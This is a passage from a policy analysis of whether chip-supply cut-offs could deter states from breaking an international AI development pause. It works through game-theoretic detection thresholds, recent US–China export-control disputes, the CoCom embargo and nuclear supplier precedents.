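The November 2026 model by Gan, the economist cited earlier on response windows, gives a way to compare the loss with the prize. In the model, two countries have agreed to pause. Each can comply or secretly advance, and each knows that the other will restart its programme if it discovers the advance in time.

Gan assumes each government values survival at 1 and full control over what happens afterwards at a further 4. If both countries pause or both advance, each gets half of that control. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a government's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do.

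| Outcome for one government | Chance of survival × value − cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both comply (C) | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and gets no answer in time (T) | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race (R) | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other breaks out (S) | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

The paper states that no evidence supports the 1 and the 4. The results are useful for seeing how the percentages change when an input changes, not for the particular percentages.

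Cheating is a gamble. If the other side finds out too late, the cheater gets 3.2. If it finds out in time, it restarts, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6, and the cheater ends up with 1.0 as well. Complying gives a certain 2.5. With q as the probability of timely detection, cheating doesn't pay when

q × R + (1 − q) × T ≤ C, which means q ≥ (T − C) ÷ (T − R).

With these payoffs, q has to be at least 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or 32 percent. At that level, a government that cheated would still succeed 68 percent of the time. The threshold only marks where cheating stops being a good bet for a government that has these payoffs and judges the odds correctly.

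"In time" means within the response window. When the country that is behind breaks out, this window is the time it needs to catch up with the paused leader. In the model, compute doubles every six months, so the window shrinks from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two.

As the window shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep the same chance of catching a breakout in time. At the start, they need to find a running breakout in an average of 31 months. By the end of the second year, that average has to fall to 15 months. After month 18.9, this much inspection costs each country more than it gains from the agreement.

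Opening trade could bring that date closer. In one variation, the follower is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader and relies entirely on its own research. It catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it requires about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At the original cost of monitoring, the two countries couldn't sustain an agreement even on the first day.

The model also suggests that withholding hardware would lengthen the window only a little. When Gan halves the growth of the follower's research capacity, as a rough stand-in for hardware restrictions, the window at the start grows from 12 months to 13.3. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter instead extends it from 12 months to 13.5. Research speed in this model rises with the square root of compute, so slowing research by a quarter takes a compute shortfall of about 44 percent. In the invented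 example, the violator reaches that shortfall only after three years. Even if the shortfall existed from the first day, the other side would gain about six weeks.

Halving the flow of ideas from the leader to the follower has a larger effect, 14.9 months, because 81 percent of the follower's initial progress in the model comes from copying the leader. That share follows from the chosen inputs, and nobody has measured it directly.

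### Adding a cut-off to the game

In Gan's game, a violator caught in time faces a race and no further punishment. The model has room for one, although the calculations from here on are an extension and not results from the paper. Let L be the extra loss that a cut-off causes such a violator. The condition becomes

q ≥ (T − C) ÷ (T − R + L).

L depends on how much worse the violator would do in the race. Suppose the cut-off halves its share of control, from a half to a quarter. The lost quarter of a prize of 4 is worth 1, and the violator has a 60 percent chance of surviving to enjoy it, so L is 0.6. The necessary chance of detection falls from 32 to 25 percent.

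That improvement would keep the agreement in the original example going until about month 27 instead of month 18.9, judging by the response windows Gan reports for later dates.

But halving the violator's share probably overstates the effect of the cut-off. Suppose instead that the two sides divide control in proportion to their compute. The violator is the hypothetical state that has 100 units and can add only 20 a year. Its rival also starts with 100 but can still add 60 a year.

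| Length of the race after the cut-off | Violator's share of control | L | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cut-off | 50% | 0 | 32% |
| 1 year | 43% | 0.17 | 30% |
| 3 years | 36% | 0.33 | 28% |
| Very long | Close to 25% | Close to 0.6 | 25% |

If the race lasts a year, the cut-off saves the inspectors only about two percentage points. It has its full benefit only if the race lasts so long that the original chip stocks no longer matter. Control might not follow compute this closely. A small compute deficit could be decisive if the first side to reach some threshold takes everything, or it could make no difference if the violator is far enough ahead.

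By the same formula, the chance of detection needed to deter a race depends on what the state gets by complying. Suppose a treaty leaves a state under embargo, so that it can expect a quarter of the control whether it complies or races. Complying is then worth 1.6 and racing 0.4, and deterring a race takes a 57 percent chance of detection. Now suppose the treaty opens trade and gives the state an equal half, while a cut-off would put it back to a quarter. Complying is then worth 2.5, racing is still worth 0.4, and a 25 percent chance is enough. The whole improvement comes from making compliance more attractive, provided that the chips delivered in the meantime don't undermine the threat of a cut-off.

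A cut-off also makes the honest side's threat to restart more believable, because racing against a violator with only a quarter of the control is worth 1.6 to the honest side instead of 1.0. This could matter a good deal if races are very dangerous. When Gan replaces the game's mild risks with those of the underlying scenario, in which a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout during the first six months of the pause.

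If suppliers in that position relied on a cut-off alone, they would avoid the danger of a race, but the penalty would have to be far more severe. With the original payoffs and no restart, a violator that expects full control would have to lose at least 22 percentage points of that control, even if inspectors were certain to detect the violation. If inspectors had only an even chance of detecting it, the violator would have to lose 44 points. A 15 percent shortage after six months seems unlikely to cause a loss that large when nobody is racing against the violator.

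The game may understate the value of the cut-off because Gan's violator can't stop once it has started. A real government that had lost its suppliers and faced a race worth 0.4 might prefer to halt its programme, and the other parties would gain from that even though the threat had failed to deter the violation.

### When the prize is larger

A value of 4 for control is modest if the winner can impose its will on every rival. Raising it to 20 and leaving everything else unchanged makes compliance worth 9.7, an unanswered breakout 16 and a race 5.8. The table gives the chance of detection needed to deter cheating.

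| Effect of the cut-off on a violator caught in time | Prize of 4 | Prize of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 62% |
| A fixed loss of 0.6 | 25% | 58% |
| Its share of control falls to 43%, as in a one-year race | 30% | 57% |
| Its share of control halves | 25% | 48% |

A fixed loss, such as a recession or several years of lost chip revenue, takes 7 points off the requirement when the prize is 4 but only 4 points when the prize is 20. A cut-off that lowers the violator's chance of winning takes away a fraction of the prize, so the loss grows with the prize. Halving the violator's share takes away 0.6 when the prize is 4 and 3 when the prize is 20.

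For an extremely large prize, the chance inspectors need of finding a violation in time approaches 70 percent, whether there is no penalty or a fixed loss. Halving the violator's share lowers it to 54 percent. Even a cut-off that left the violator no chance of control would still require a 44 percent chance, because the penalty applies only if inspectors find the violation in time.

Suppliers should therefore judge a cut-off mainly by how much it slows the violator's AI programme, and much less by how much it harms the economy. Refusing to supply ordinary chips for cars and phones, for example, could do enormous economic damage without delaying AI training.

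An agreement may still be affordable when the prize is larger. Each country's gain from cooperating rises from 1.5 to 3.9, so each would pay about 2.6 times as much for monitoring, while the monitoring needed rises by a factor of about 2.5. It is uncertain whether inspectors could reach 62 percent, however much countries spent.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* has a simpler model that is just as sensitive to the prize. Aarne and Petrie set the value of continued cooperation at 1 and assume that any detected cheating starts a race. Cheating is then worthwhile if

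value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × chance that the first cheater wins > 1.

They think a value of 1.5 for winning and a 10 percent risk of catastrophe are reasonable for illustration. With those values, a government would cheat only if it believed it had at least a 74 percent chance of winning. Cutting off chip supplies directly lowers that chance. If a head start gave the violator an 80 percent chance and the expected loss of supplies lowered it to 70 percent, the threat would be enough to deter it.

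If winning is worth 2, however, the threshold falls to 56 percent. Aarne and Petrie say that a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount would put the value of winning between 2 and 10. At 10, cheating is worthwhile with any chance of winning above 11 percent, and it is hard to imagine a cut-off that would reduce the chances of a state with a large stock of chips below that. Their model treats losing to a rival as no better than a catastrophe. They acknowledge that most states would prefer defeat to destruction, so the formula somewhat understates the temptation to cheat.

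Governments may also come to value the prize more after they sign. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that an active conflict could increase the pressure to develop more advanced AI, because either side might expect a decisive military advantage from it. The threat of a cut-off that was enough to deter a government in peacetime could then fail during a war over something else.

No supply penalty works once a breakout has fully succeeded. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could force suppliers to sell it chips, or perhaps use its AI to make the chips itself. In Gan's game, too, nobody can punish a breakout discovered too late. This is why Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a deterrent in which rivals sabotage any state's attempt at AI dominance before it succeeds. A cut-off would also have to work before then, but by denying a programme new chips instead of disabling the ones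 it has.

There is an exception if a breakout can succeed without winning the race. The game counts a breakout as successful once the follower overtakes the paused leader. In one simulation the follower overtakes, but the leader restarts when the 36-month pause ends and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. If a temporary lead isn't decisive, suppliers can still influence the rest of the race.

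### The supplier's own temptation

The calculations so far assume that the supplier keeps to the treaty. But the United States is both a leading supplier and a leading contender, and it might be the one that cheats. If it could deny chips to its rival regardless of who broke the treaty, it would expect three-quarters of the control in any race. Its race payoff would rise from 1.0 to 1.6 (0.6 × (1 + 3) − 0.8). Getting caught would then hurt it less, so deterring it would take a 44 percent chance of detection (0.7 ÷ 1.6), or 88 percent with a prize of 20.

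The power that lowers the requirement for the buyer from 32 to 25 percent thus raises it for the supplier from 32 to 44.

Even the 44 percent figure holds only if the buyer would restart its own programme when it caught the supplier cheating. If the buyer can expect only a quarter of the control, it gets 0.4 from racing and 0.6 from waiting, so it would do better to wait. The supplier could then expect the full 3.2 whether or not it was caught. With a prize of 4, the buyer's threat to restart is believable only if the embargo leaves the buyer more than a third of the control. In the invented example, the buyer would have that much in any race shorter than five years.

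A supplier this strong also has less reason to sign. If it would do equally well in a race without a treaty, its gain from cooperating falls from 1.5 to 0.9. By Gan's figures, monitoring strict enough to deter it would lower its payoff by about 1.3, assuming the other side has 12 months to respond. That is more than the supplier would gain, so it would rather refuse. Kokotajlo tentatively told 80,000 Hours that the United States is probably less likely than China to want a deal, because it is in the lead and may think things are going well enough.

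The country that is behind could offer concessions to bring the leader in, as Aarne and Petrie suggest. If the treaty gave the supplier about 55 percent of the control under cooperation and the buyer 45, deterring either of them would take a 32 percent chance of detection, the same as without a cut-off. An embargo that the supplier can use in any race only moves control from the buyer to the supplier, so it raises the supplier's incentive to cheat by as much as it lowers the buyer's. It improves on the original game only if the supplier can't use it after cheating.

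A supplier could also invent a violation in order to begin a race with its rival already cut off. *AI 2040*, a July 2026 critique of Plan A, discusses a similar risk if each country could destroy the other's compute. A country whose economy depended less on AI chips might start the destruction deliberately and come out ahead.

With the payoffs used here, the supplier would do worse by breaking the treaty and blaming the other side. It gets 1.6 from the resulting race and 2.5 from continued compliance. But the difference stays at 0.9 however large the prize becomes, which is a small margin when control is worth 20. A government that expected slightly more than three-quarters of the control, or thought a race slightly less dangerous, could easily decide to break the treaty.

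But the United States couldn't carry out the whole cut-off by itself. To hold three-quarters of the control after cheating, it would need Taiwan and South Korea to keep supplying American firms, and the Netherlands and Japan to keep refusing to sell to a buyer that had complied with the treaty.

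## Judging whether the supplier states would keep the cut-off in force

A cut-off does most of its damage after the first year, so suppliers would have to keep refusing sales long after the violation had left the news. Governments have often given up sooner, because their companies were losing money, the target withheld something in return, or their allies wouldn't join in.

### Lost sales

In April 2025 the Trump administration began to require a licence for sales to China of the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 export rules. This amounted to a ban. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could no longer sell, and expected to lose about $8 billion of revenue in the following quarter. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied the White House, and in July, three months after the ban began, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant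 the licences. In August the administration asked for 15 percent of the revenue from the sales in return.

The next reversal came on 8 December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) says the H200 is nearly six times as powerful as the H20, and argues that the deal sets a bad precedent for later negotiations. The government collects its share as a tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way from Taiwan to China.

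Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of these licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. It then stopped shipping them without saying why. A 25% fee on those sales is $600 million, which is very little for the US government, so the fee probably didn't drive the policy. Nvidia's lost sales and the wider trade talks with China were more likely reasons for it.

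Officials can also weaken a control without repealing it. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the Bureau of Industry and Security, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. Rhodium Group describes reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the bureau. If these accounts are right, officials might quietly resume licensing chip sales to a violator while the cut-off remained law.

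### Whether selling creates leverage

Supporters of chip sales argue that they make China dependent on the United States. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, defended the H20 decision in July 2025 by saying that Chinese developers should get used to American technology. Nvidia's chips come with software that programmers spend years learning. A customer who has built its systems on that software can't easily switch, but a ban would force it to turn to Huawei.

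A supplier state can only threaten to withhold chips if it sells them, but those sales also make it less willing to stop. In 2025 Nvidia had billions of dollars at stake and got the ban on its chip sales lifted. A state that believes dependence builds up over decades also has a reason never to cut a customer off, since doing so once would persuade the customer to buy elsewhere for good.

Beijing has also tried to avoid becoming dependent on imported chips. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), another Reuters report, cites an account from July that officials might let Chinese firms import fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, and that they wanted the firms to use these for training and run finished models on Chinese processors. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, adds that companies must keep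 outside the mainland most of the H200s they are allowed to buy.

That last condition may unintentionally help the suppliers, because the Malaysian government can cut the power to a chip in a Malaysian data centre even though a Chinese company owns it.

Chinese companies want far more American chips than Beijing allows. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly ordered over 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that needs no special licence, and by October 2026 a server with eight H200s cost about three times as much in mainland China as a year earlier. So China depends somewhat on American chips, at least for now. But a government can override that dependence if it cares enough about independence, and a government planning to break a treaty presumably would.

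### Retaliation and the truce

China's main leverage is its control of minerals. It produces 99 percent of the world's primary gallium and about 80 percent of its natural graphite, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). In December 2024, China responded to new American chip controls by banning sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

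In April 2025, during a tariff war, China began to require licences for exports of seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Within about two months, Ford and Suzuki had halted some production for lack of parts. The United States responded in late May by blocking sales of chip design software to China, then lifted the block in early July after China agreed to release more magnets. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the resumption of Nvidia's H20 chip sales to China to the same deal.

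The two governments did this again in the autumn. On 29 September the United States extended its export blacklist to any company at least half owned by firms already on it (the affiliates rule). Ten days later China announced much broader rare-earth controls, along with controls on lithium battery technology and some industrial diamonds. Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October and agreed on a truce.

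| | China suspended or cut | The United States suspended or cut |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | The October 2025 controls, and the ban on selling the US gallium, germanium and antimony | The affiliates rule |
| Shipping | Port fees on American ships | Port fees on Chinese ships |
| Tariffs | Extra tariffs on American farm goods | Half of a 20 percent tariff linked to the drug fentanyl |
| Kept in force | The April 2025 licences for seven rare earths | Controls on the best chips and on chipmaking machines |

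China therefore forced the United States to withdraw a new control within six weeks, but it didn't get the older and more important ones lifted. The H200 decision followed the truce by about five weeks, and it is hard to know how much the minerals influenced it.

More recent events are somewhat encouraging for a cut-off. China's Commerce Ministry protested that the November 2026 rule on rented chips broke the understandings between the two leaders, and warned of countermeasures. But on 24 November it extended its suspension of the minerals ban to 27 January 2027, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports a similar extension for the October 2025 controls, to 10 January. Beijing may be less ready to retaliate than Washington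 fears, or it may be waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the new rule. A full cut-off would go much further than that rule, and Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that China could still escalate if the next chip measure went further.

Retaliation may also work faster than the cut-off. In the earlier invented example, a violator that had been importing two-thirds of its new chips is 15 percent short after six months. In 2025 carmakers were closing production lines after two months. Supplier governments would hear from angry manufacturers and their workers before the violator's AI programme had slowed much. The governments could reduce this problem by stockpiling rare earths and magnets beforehand, which is probably much cheaper than stockpiling chips.

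Smaller supplier states have also backed down. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order taking control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips for cars. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, carmakers in several countries ran short of chips, and the Dutch suspended the order on 19 November.

| Measure | In force | What followed |
|---|---|---|
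| Dutch refusal to let EUV machines go to China | Since 2019 | Still in force |
| US ban on the H200 | About two years | Sales allowed for a share of the revenue |
| US ban on the H20 | Three months | Sales allowed, later for a share of the revenue |
| Dutch order on Nexperia | Seven weeks | Suspended after Chinese retaliation |
| US affiliates rule | Six weeks | Suspended for a year in the truce |
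| US block on chip design software | Five weeks | Lifted in exchange for magnets |

These cases aren't representative of export controls, since many American restrictions have stayed in place for years. But the longest-lasting control among them covers machines that China never had in production. Most of the others took away something a company was already selling or a customer was already using. A treaty cut-off would do the same if the treaty had opened trade, so a violator could reasonably expect strong pressure to end it within months.

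### Taiwan's position

China could hurt Taiwan more than it could hurt any other supplier. About 30 percent of Taiwan's exports went to mainland China and Hong Kong in 2024. Taiwan imports nearly all its energy and stores enough liquefied natural gas for less than two weeks, so even a partial blockade could threaten its power supply, including TSMC's. China claims Taiwan as its territory and regularly sends warships and aircraft around it.

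If China were the violator, Taiwan would have to consider whether refusing to sell it chips could provoke an attack. Some people argue that China holds back partly because it needs Taiwanese chips, so a cut-off would remove a reason for restraint. This seems only partly right, because American rules already deny China most of TSMC's best AI chips, and China couldn't gain much by seizing Taiwan's fabs, which would soon fail without foreign parts and engineers. A treaty that restored sales would make a cut-off more dangerous, because China would then lose more from it.

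Taiwan also depends on the United States for weapons and protection, so it would find it hard to refuse an American request. It has been willing to act against China's chip industry, as when it added Huawei and SMIC in June 2025 to its own list of companies that exporters need a licence to supply. It was less firm that September, when it announced limits on chip exports to South Africa in a dispute over the status of its office there, then suspended them two days later after South Africa asked for talks.

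Taiwan would therefore probably keep the cut-off in force as long as it expected American help. If the United States started to bargain with the violator, Taiwan would have little reason to keep taking the risk of withholding chips.

### What the allies can legally refuse

The United States has a much wider range of export powers than its allies. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, which covers the law as of early 2025, finds that the allies can all put chips and chipmaking equipment on national control lists, even without agreement from the Wassenaar members. They have weaker powers to restrict sales to particular buyers, stop services and control goods abroad.

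| State | Power it could use | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | An EU regulation lets member states control extra goods for public security. The Dutch used it for chipmaking machines in 2023 | No blacklist of buyers, short of sanctions |
| Germany | The same regulation, which could cover lithography optics | No blacklist of buyers, short of sanctions |
| Japan | A 1949 law on foreign trade. It added 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in 2023 | Its blacklist covers only buyers linked to certain weapons and military uses |
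| South Korea | National lists, and a law that stops firms from transferring important industrial technology | Narrower power over particular buyers than the US has |
| Taiwan | National lists, and rules against helping China's chip industry | Narrower power over particular buyers than the US has |

EU sanctions need the agreement of all 27 member states, so one government friendly to the violator could delay them. A national licence rule avoids this problem, because the Dutch government could deny every application from the violator on its own.

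Repairs are harder to stop because, although a control list can cover spare parts and software, the allies restrict services such as repair only when they support weapons of mass destruction. In October 2022 the United States took the view that helping China make advanced chips could count as such support, and barred its citizens from doing so without a licence. The allies didn't follow, but they might after a treaty breach, since the treaty would presumably describe the forbidden AI as a danger comparable to those weapons.

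No ally has a real equivalent of the American rules on goods made abroad, so an ally's firms can sometimes avoid its export controls by producing in another country. In 2019 Japan tightened licensing for several chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. According to a World Bank analysis cited by CSIS, Japanese firms responded by making the chemicals at their subsidiaries in South Korea, where the licence rule didn't apply.

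The Wassenaar Arrangement can't fill these gaps. Adding an item to its lists needs every member's consent, including Russia's, and can take three years. Its founding document also rules out measures directed against any one state.

The allies can also be slow to use powers they already have. Japan and the Netherlands announced their controls on chipmaking equipment in March 2023, but Japan's took effect in July and the Netherlands' in September. Meanwhile, China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022.

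### How far American rules can replace allied ones

The United States could try to cover these gaps itself. Under rules issued in December 2024, it claims authority over foreign chipmaking equipment that contains any chip made with American tools. In practice, every chip is made with such tools, so the rules cover nearly every machine an ally's company could sell. They also applied to South Korean memory chips, with a possible exemption if South Korea adopted similar controls.

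The MATCH Act would make this approach automatic for chipmaking tools. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece*, which supports the bill, says that if allies missed the bill's 150-day deadline, the Commerce Department would apply American rules to their equipment and to servicing it. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* says a firm like ASML that disobeyed could face fines, seizure of assets and the loss of American technology.

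ASML would probably obey, since it builds part of its equipment in the United States, but the Dutch government might resist. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, has said that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). The foreign ministry objected that each country should set its own export rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*), and members of parliament have written to Congress urging it to rethink the MATCH Act (The Hague Insider, 2026, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*). According to a Reuters report relayed by Chinese state media, the Dutch government plans to ask Washington not to enforce the bill if it passes, and may consider European countermeasures (Ma, 2026, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*).

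The Dutch are willing to cooperate on chips. In June 2026, Sjoerdsma signed up to Pax Silica, an American-led group on chip and AI supply chains, in the same week that he lobbied against the bill (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). They object to losing the power to decide, and to losing about a fifth of ASML's sales.

Congress seems less and less concerned about this. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July that lawmakers had moved three China export measures into the annual defence bill. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed adding several chip bills to it, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026).

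American rules on foreign goods would be most useful to a treaty cut-off in its first months, while the allies were still writing their own. They would be a poor permanent basis for it, since a single reversal in Washington would release every supplier that was refusing to sell only because American law required it. They would also be useless if the United States were the violator.

### What CoCom showed over 45 years

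From 1949 to 1994, the Western allies ran a joint embargo on the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which was not based on a treaty. Officials from the member countries, 17 by the end, met in Paris and agreed on lists of weapons, nuclear goods and industrial technology. Each country then enforced the lists under its own law. Any member could veto another's request for an exception to allow a sale. CoCom is therefore good evidence that suppliers can withhold technology for decades by relying on national law and a shared purpose.

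The members stayed together mainly because they feared the Soviet Union. All but a few relied on American troops or weapons, and in the early years many also relied on American money. A 1951 US law threatened to end aid to countries that shipped strategic goods to the Soviet bloc, though presidents kept granting exceptions.

The members were much less united about China. During the Korean War they adopted a stricter embargo on China than on the Soviet Union. Britain wanted the trade back once the fighting stopped, and it dropped the extra restrictions in 1957, only four years after the war ended. Most other members soon did the same, but the United States kept its own embargo until 1971.

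The worst quarrel was over a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan barred American companies from supplying equipment for the pipeline. In June 1982 he extended the ban to American companies' European subsidiaries and to European firms that used American technology under licence. Britain ordered its companies to ignore the ban, and France ordered one of its own to deliver compressors. The United States punished firms that defied the ban, but Reagan lifted the sanctions in November in return for little more than joint studies of trade policy, and the pipeline went ahead.

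The Europeans wanted the gas and the jobs, but they also resented being asked to give up more trade than the Americans. Reagan had ended an embargo on American grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1981, so American farmers were selling to Moscow while Washington told European engineering firms not to. The Dutch could make a similar complaint today. The United States has licensed H200 sales to China since December 2025, while Congress considers stopping ASML from repairing old machines there. If the United States let its companies keep selling to a violator but expected its allies to refuse, the cut-off would probably break down in the same way.

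CoCom also missed sales that its members had agreed to prevent. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines for shaping submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the computer controls. The companies described the goods as simpler models that needed no special approval. CoCom learned of the sale in 1985 from an employee of a Japanese trading company, but Japanese investigators at first accepted Toshiba Machine's denials.

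American officials blamed the machines for quieter Soviet submarines, though the submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived. Congress banned imports from both companies for three years, and Japan raised its penalties and hired more inspectors, but this came years after the Soviet shipyard had begun using the machines. The contract was worth only about $17 million, yet a few machines from one dishonest company were enough to cause serious harm.

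CoCom ended in March 1994 because the Soviet Union no longer existed and CoCom's members wanted to trade with Russia. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it two years later, included Russia and gave no member a veto over another's sales. Suppliers therefore kept up CoCom's embargo for as long as they agreed on who was dangerous. A government that broke an AI treaty might create similar agreement, but a change of leader or a promise to comply could end it well before the danger had passed.

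### Whether proof of a breach would unite the suppliers

The supplier states responded faster to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 than to American worries about Chinese chips. The EU, Britain, Japan, Canada and Taiwan announced technology controls on Russia within days, and South Korea followed shortly after. After the American controls on China in October 2022, Japan took nine months to bring its equipment rules into force and the Netherlands took eleven.

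Everyone could see Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and the suppliers agreed that it was wrong. This suggests that clear proof of a treaty breach would unite them better than ordinary rivalry does. But Russia bought less than 0.1 percent of the world's chips, by the industry's figures, so its case doesn't show how long the suppliers would take to cut off a country that bought a fifth of ASML's output. Even with the suppliers united, chips kept reaching Russia through traders in Hong Kong, Turkey and elsewhere.

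A breach might also frighten some suppliers into abandoning the cut-off. A small country that thought the violator was about to win the AI race might want to be on good terms with it.

An illegal training run would be harder to prove than an invasion. Inspectors might have a satellite picture of cooling equipment, a record of missing chips and a defector's testimony. The accused government could reply that it was using the building to run finished models, or that the missing chips had failed. In a similar dispute, the United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Russia denied it, much of the evidence was secret, and NATO's foreign ministers didn't formally back the finding until December 2018.

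A delay like that would make a cut-off ineffective. If suppliers argued for a year before acting, the violator in the invented example would receive all 40 units it had planned to import, so a breakout that took a year would lose none of its chip supply.

Doubt about the evidence would weaken some parts of the cut-off more than others. Any one of the Netherlands, Japan and the United States could stop a new production line, but South Korea and the United States would both have to withhold high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and every country with chips to rent would have to refuse. Suppose, for illustration, that each government acts independently, with a 90 percent chance of refusing if the evidence is clear and a 50 percent chance if it is disputed. Disputed evidence would then lower the chance of stopping a new production line from 99.9 percent to 87.5 percent, and the chance of cutting off HBM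 from 81 percent to 25 percent.

| Supply | Who has to refuse | Chance it works with clear evidence | With disputed evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines for a new production line | Any one of three | 99.9% | 88% |
| Foreign HBM | Both of two | 81% | 25% |
| Rented chips | All of ten | 35% | 0.1% |

Governments watch each other, so the true chances would be closer together. Once two or three suppliers refused to sell, others would find it easier to follow, but if one resumed sales, the rest would be less willing to keep losing money. Each of the three toolmaking countries might also hope that another would refuse and face the retaliation instead. Still, the supplies whose cut-off depends most on agreement are the ones a violator would miss first, so if the evidence of a violation were disputed, mainly the slower part of the penalty would remain.

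Supplier states would also care who made the accusation, since the United States might invent a violation to get its rival cut off. Allied governments that remember the false claims about Iraq's weapons in 2003 would want to see the evidence for themselves. Courts might ask for it too, since EU judges have annulled sanctions on companies, including Iran's Bank Mellat, for insufficient evidence.

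## Comparing the cut-off with nuclear supply penalties

Since the 1970s, nuclear suppliers have refused reactors, fuel and equipment to states that misuse them. These refusals are the closest precedent for a supply penalty that depends on a state's conduct. They are based mostly on national law, so suppliers could continue them even if the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) ended.

### How nuclear suppliers can punish a violator

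The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) consists of 48 governments that coordinate their nuclear exports. Seven of them, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975, after India's first nuclear test showed that a buyer could misuse technology sold for peaceful purposes. The IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), which contains the group's own account, explains that members agree on guidelines by consensus and apply them through their own export laws. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and the group doesn't decide on individual sales. Some early members had not joined the NPT, so the group has never needed every supplier to belong to it.

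The group puts the most sensitive goods on its Trigger List. Members should sell these to a state without nuclear weapons only if the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies safeguards to all of that state's peaceful nuclear activities. Safeguards are the inspections and records the agency uses to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. Under the guidelines in the IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016), the buyer also promises to accept new safeguards on the goods if the original agreement ends. If the agency can no longer inspect the goods and the buyer refuses other checks, the buyer should let the supplier take them back.

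When a supplier suspects a violation, the members consult each other, and each should consider suspending sales in the meantime. If the IAEA's board finds that a state has broken its safeguards obligations, the members meet within a month, according to the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Netherlands* (2011). But each government decides for itself whether to stop selling.

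The United States writes stronger terms into its own agreements. Kerr and Nikitin (2026), in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, explain that if a buyer without recognised nuclear weapons explodes a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement, the United States can normally demand the return of the material and equipment it supplied, along with any plutonium or enriched uranium the buyer made with them. But a president may waive these terms if insisting on them would seriously harm American non-proliferation aims or security.

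Under Article XII of its Statute, the IAEA's board calls on a violator to correct the breach and reports it to the UN Security Council. If the state doesn't comply within a reasonable time, the board can itself suspend nuclear assistance and call for the return of supplied goods. It can't freeze bank accounts or block ordinary trade. Fischer, Szasz and Goldblat point out in *IAEA safeguards sanctions* that the agency's sanctions are all nuclear. By 2022 there had been six cases of safeguards non-compliance, according to the VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna (VCDNP, 2022).

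A right of return is hard to enforce. A supplier can't easily ship home a power reactor that weighs thousands of tonnes and has become radioactive. AI chips would be much easier to move, since servers holding 100,000 H100s weigh about 1,600 tonnes, or roughly 80 lorryloads. But the violator would have to let the supplier into the data centre, and a government in the middle of a breakout presumably wouldn't.

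### Leaving the treaty

Article X of the NPT lets a state withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state must describe those events to the other parties and the Security Council. Bunn and Timerbaev argue that this wording allows the other parties and the Council to judge whether the reasons are good enough.

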